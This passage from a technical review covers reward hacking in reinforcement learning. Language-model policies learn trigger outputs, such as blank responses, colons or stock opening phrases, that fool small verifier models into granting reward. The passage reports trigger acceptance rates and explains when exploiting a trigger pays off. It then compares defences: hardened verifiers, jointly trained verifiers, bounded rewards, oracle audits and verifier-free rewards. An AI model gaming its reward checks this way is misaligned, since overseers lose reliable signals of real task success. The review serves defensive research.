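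They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version on all 180,000 examples to output YES or NO. No language model supplied the new labels, which avoids copying a judge's tendency to accept empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which labelled the original examples, accepted 66.8% of the triggers in the probe.

The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted 0.1% of the fake responses on average, and 2.9% for the worst combination of trigger and dataset. It accepted none on the three mathematics datasets. Multi-sub RM is a good control because it has the same base model and was trained on the same 160,000 original examples, without the new ones. It accepted 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the untuned model, so the original examples account for most of the improvement. On mathematics, Multi-sub RM's rate was already at or near zero, so the new examples could reduce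 it very little.

The difference shows up on NaturalReasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each verifier accepted the response.

| Response | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM, 7B | Master-RM, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 11.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Full stop | 1.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Colon | 11.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
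| "Solution" | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| **Average of all ten** | **5.2** | **0.7** | **3.6** |

The new training examples were all complete sentences, yet acceptance of blanks fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, so the verifier seems to have learned something broader than a list of phrases. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on nearly every trigger in the table, so there is no sign that a verifier needs 32 billion parameters to resist them.

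Training on 20,000 extra rejections could have made the verifier too strict. The first sentence of a response sometimes contains the answer, particularly for a simple factual question, and labeling that sentence as a rejection would teach the verifier to reject correct answers. The tests show little harm. The verifier's agreement with human judges on 500 responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. On VerifyBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, its accuracy was 94.45% on the main part, compared with 95.00% for Multi-sub RM, and 84.40% on the harder part, compared with 82.50%.

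Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy with Master-RM, so whether it resists exploitation during reinforcement learning is unknown. They tested it on only ten inputs, all of them blanks, punctuation or opening phrases. They did not test the random strings, invented justifications and imitation system messages that fooled the verifiers in Huang and colleagues' probe. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

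The recipe is easy to adapt. A verifier that reads only the extracted answer should be trained on the same kinds of nonsense in place of that answer, including lone brackets and random strings of several lengths. It is unclear whether this works as well for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, since the smallest Master-RM has 7 billion parameters, and untuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 3 billion were easier to fool than the 7-billion one in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

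### Hardening against triggers already found

Li and colleagues tested a retrained judge in reinforcement learning. Without a defense, five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K had collapsed, mostly to empty outputs within about 170 steps. They then used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to a model, to teach the 30-billion-parameter judge to reject known triggers, and repeated the reinforcement learning runs.

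Gupta and Joshi report that hardening prevented all eight collapses. Over ten seeds, the median number of false positives per run fell about fourfold, from 168 to 40. The average fell further, from 655 to 42, because hardening also eliminated the few runs with very high counts that had pulled it far above the median.

The absence of collapse is unlikely to be luck. If the researchers did ten hardened runs on each dataset and the true collapse rate had stayed at 40%, the chance of no collapse in 20 runs would be about 1 in 27,000. The same result would still be compatible with a collapse rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

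Newly found triggers still fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. By the break-even rule from the previous section, a trigger accepted 31% of the time has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the question only when the policy solves that question less than 31% of the time. Hardening therefore reduces the number of questions on which exploitation is worthwhile, but some remain.

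The experiment tested one policy with one judge, and that judge was much larger than a compact verifier. A developer with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier can copy the procedure, but should expect to repeat it. After each round, the developer must test the new verifier on triggers that were not in its training data.

### Repairing a run that has already gone wrong

Replacing the verifier is not enough if the policy already relies on a trigger. A sound verifier rejects every response that contains the trigger, so if all eight responses to a question contain it, the question contributes nothing to the update and the policy cannot unlearn the trigger from that question.

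Recovery therefore depends on how many honest responses remain. In the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues studied, 99.2% of the responses were openers. With groups of eight, only about 6% of groups would contain at least one response that was not an opener, and that response would also have to be correct to earn a reward. It is much faster to return to a checkpoint saved before the training reward diverged from the oracle reward, fix the verifier and resume training. Saving checkpoints frequently reduces the amount of training that has to be repeated.

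Responses from the damaged part of the run should not go into later training data, because a model trained on them can learn the same hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that in the coding study where this happened, selecting examples by their true reward instead of the checker's reward removed the problem.

### Cooper: training the verifier alongside the policy

A hardened verifier stays fixed while the policy's answers keep changing, so it may become less accurate during training. Gupta and Joshi describe one verifier, which scored individual reasoning steps, that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. Another rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Neither verifier had reference answers, so the effect may be smaller for answer checkers, which do.

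Cooper, by Hong and colleagues, updates the verifier at every training step. The verifier learns to score a correct response from the policy (the positive example) above a version that another language model has rewritten to be wrong (the negative example). For each question, Cooper picks the positive example at random from the responses that the rules accept. It constructs the negative example instead of using a rejected response, because a rejection by the rules is weak evidence that a response is wrong.

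The verifier's update minimises this loss, averaged over the questions in the batch:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(q, a, o^{+}) - R(q, a, o^{-})\big)$$

Here R is the verifier's raw score for question q, reference answer a and a response, o⁺ is the positive example, o⁻ is the negative one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the positive example scores 3 higher, the loss is 0.05 and the verifier has little left to learn from the pair.

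Pairing helps because both examples share the policy's current vocabulary and layout, so the verifier can distinguish them only by what changed when the answer became wrong. A stylistic habit that the policy has just learned appears in both examples, so the verifier is not trained to reward it.

But every negative example in this method is a rewritten correct solution, so the verifier would hardly ever be trained on the policy's triggers, such as a lone bracket or a random string. If the rules accept none of the responses to a question, that question also has no positive example and presumably contributes no pair. These are the hard questions, where a trigger has the largest advantage. An obvious extension would add negative examples from responses that the verifier scored highly but a stronger judge rejected. Hong and colleagues' algorithm does not include this step.

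Cooper also needs more computation and memory than many other remedies. With 1,024 questions per step, as in Huang and colleagues' runs, the separate model would rewrite up to 1,024 whole solutions at each step, and the verifier would need its own training pass and the memory for it. With Cooper, Hong and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs showed the small gain in accuracy described earlier.

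### Limiting what the model can award

A developer can reduce how much of the reward the model verifier controls instead of improving the verifier. In HERO, a method by Tao and colleagues, rules sort the responses to a question into accepted and rejected, and a reward model ranks the responses within each set. Rejected responses receive scores between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1−β and 1+β. With α and β at 0.05, the best rejected response scores 0.05 and the worst accepted one 0.95. So when a group has at least one accepted response, a rejected response with a trigger that the reward model scores highly still gets a much lower reward than an accepted one.

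The limit may not work when the rules reject every response in a group, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes any narrowing of the range. If the reward model scores a trigger at 0.05 and the other seven responses at −0.05, the trigger's advantage is 2.65, the same as if a verifier had accepted only the trigger. HERO also multiplies each question's rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which the same division would cancel. Tao and colleagues found that the weights improved results, so their implementation may not divide in this way.

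Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer policy than most in this field, on 2,000 problems that rules can check. HERO averaged 62.0 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for rules alone and 56.4 for the reward model alone. On two benchmarks with answers that are hard to verify, HERO averaged 66.3, rules alone 57.1 and the reward model alone 54.6. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference. They also report that adding the two rewards made training unstable. They did not compare the training reward with a stronger judge's or test for triggers, so the results support HERO's accuracy but provide little evidence about exploitation.

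*VeriGate* is a related design. When every response to a question fails, and only then, it consults a reward model that scores reasoning steps. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the hacking that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward. This is a little surprising, because a trigger can raise the reward most on questions where every response fails.

### Using a stronger judge for some steps

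If the small verifier cannot be made safe, a stronger judge can supply the reward part of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments, where a program could serve as a perfect judge, or oracle. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, using the oracle at every tenth step only delayed the collapse of runs that would otherwise have stalled at low accuracy. Preventing collapse required the oracle at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

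These intervals fit the earlier result that a trigger accepted 80% of the time slowed training, while one accepted half the time did little harm. If the faulty verifier always accepts a trigger and the oracle always rejects it, the trigger earns a reward in nine tenths of the steps with one interval and in half of them with the other. Switching the oracle off later in the run would be risky because the trigger persists, so the policy would start exploiting the verifier from a much higher trigger frequency than before.

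At the GPT-4o prices used earlier, judging all 8,192 responses at every second step of a 500-step run would cost about $4,400, while judging them at every tenth step would cost about $900. In a hybrid verifier, the oracle has to judge only the responses that the rules reject, which cuts both costs by about half. A large open model on the developer's own hardware could replace GPT-4o. Either judge needs its own probe, as the oracle in an audit does.

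Moya and colleagues propose projected audit correction, a more efficient way to use a stronger judge. An audit checks whether an accepted response is really correct. The method computes the parameter change that would make the audited false positives less probable, then removes the part of that change that would slow the growth of the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted response is either correct or a false positive, so if the acceptance rate keeps growing as before, any probability that false positives lose goes to correct responses. In small simulations, the correction without this adjustment at first reduced correct answers as well.

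One experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning but the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned a reward. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2% were.

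The conditions for this result were favourable. The researchers first trained the policy on examples of which 30% were hacks, so audits could find many hacks from the first step. Audits would take a long time to find a trigger that appears once in a million responses. The audits were also always right, and the theory assumes a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. In Huang and colleagues' runs, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would require about 1,100 verdicts per step. Over 500 steps, that would cost roughly $1,200 to $1,900 with GPT-4o, less than using an oracle at every second step.

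### Why noise correction misses exploits

Another family of methods leaves the verifier alone and corrects the update for its known error rates. Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate FPR, and J is one minus the sum of its two error rates. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With the invented verifier from the first section, an accepted answer counts as 1.27 and a rejected one as −0.07. These values differ by 1/J, so a poor verifier makes the updates very noisy. The method must apply the correction after GRPO normalises the rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it.

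A second version, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that the rules reject to a small verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction, when the checker's false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, researchers estimated reward models' error rates from labelled examples, and the gains on mathematics reached 6.7 points.

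All these experiments used reinforcement learning, but none included a false positive that the model could exploit. The correction would be unlikely to help in that case because it depends only on the verdict. An accepted bracket counts as 1.27, the same as an accepted correct answer, so the update reinforces both equally. Estimating the error rates again as the exploit spreads does not separate them either. It only lowers J, which makes the updates noisier.

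Errors that follow a pattern can defeat the correction even without a trigger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the reference answers were wrong and came from the model's own mistakes. The forward correction failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels worked. Noise correction is therefore reasonable for a rule-based checker that rejects too many correct answers, but poor for a model verifier that is being exploited.

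### Rewards that need no verifier

One remedy is to remove the verifier entirely. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. The policy's own final answer does not affect the reward, so it cannot earn reward by writing an answer that fools a verifier.

If a question has a single correct form of answer, this reward equals, on average, the reward from exact matching. For example, a policy whose reasoning narrows the answer to two equally likely candidates gets 0.5, the average it would earn by guessing between them. Tao and colleagues say the method performs about as well as training with a verifier, and it saves the memory and computing time of a second model.

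However, this approach brings back the false negatives that led developers to add model verifiers. A policy that would write 45° gets little credit when the reference is π/4. Gupta and Joshi note that adding equivalent forms of the reference helped only slightly.

A variant called RLPR (Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the average probability of the reference answer's tokens instead of the probability of the whole answer. On general questions, this reward separated correct from incorrect responses better than a rule-based checker or a model verifier did. Its ROC-AUC against human labels was about 0.90, compared with 0.61 and 0.69. (The ROC-AUC is the chance that a correct response scores higher than a wrong one.)

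However, the average can be high even when the policy gives the decisive token a low probability. Suppose a reference answer has ten tokens, and the policy gives nine predictable ones a probability of 0.99 and the decisive one 0.01. The probability of the whole answer is 0.009, but the average is 0.89. Probability rewards also give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Gupta and Joshi point out that the same method has scored differently in papers that used different graders for the final evaluation.

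Some methods do without reference answers by treating the most common answer in a group as correct. In one study, only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely agreed with a wrong majority. The rewards become less accurate later in training, when the policy's wrong answers start to agree. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Obtaining reference answers for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
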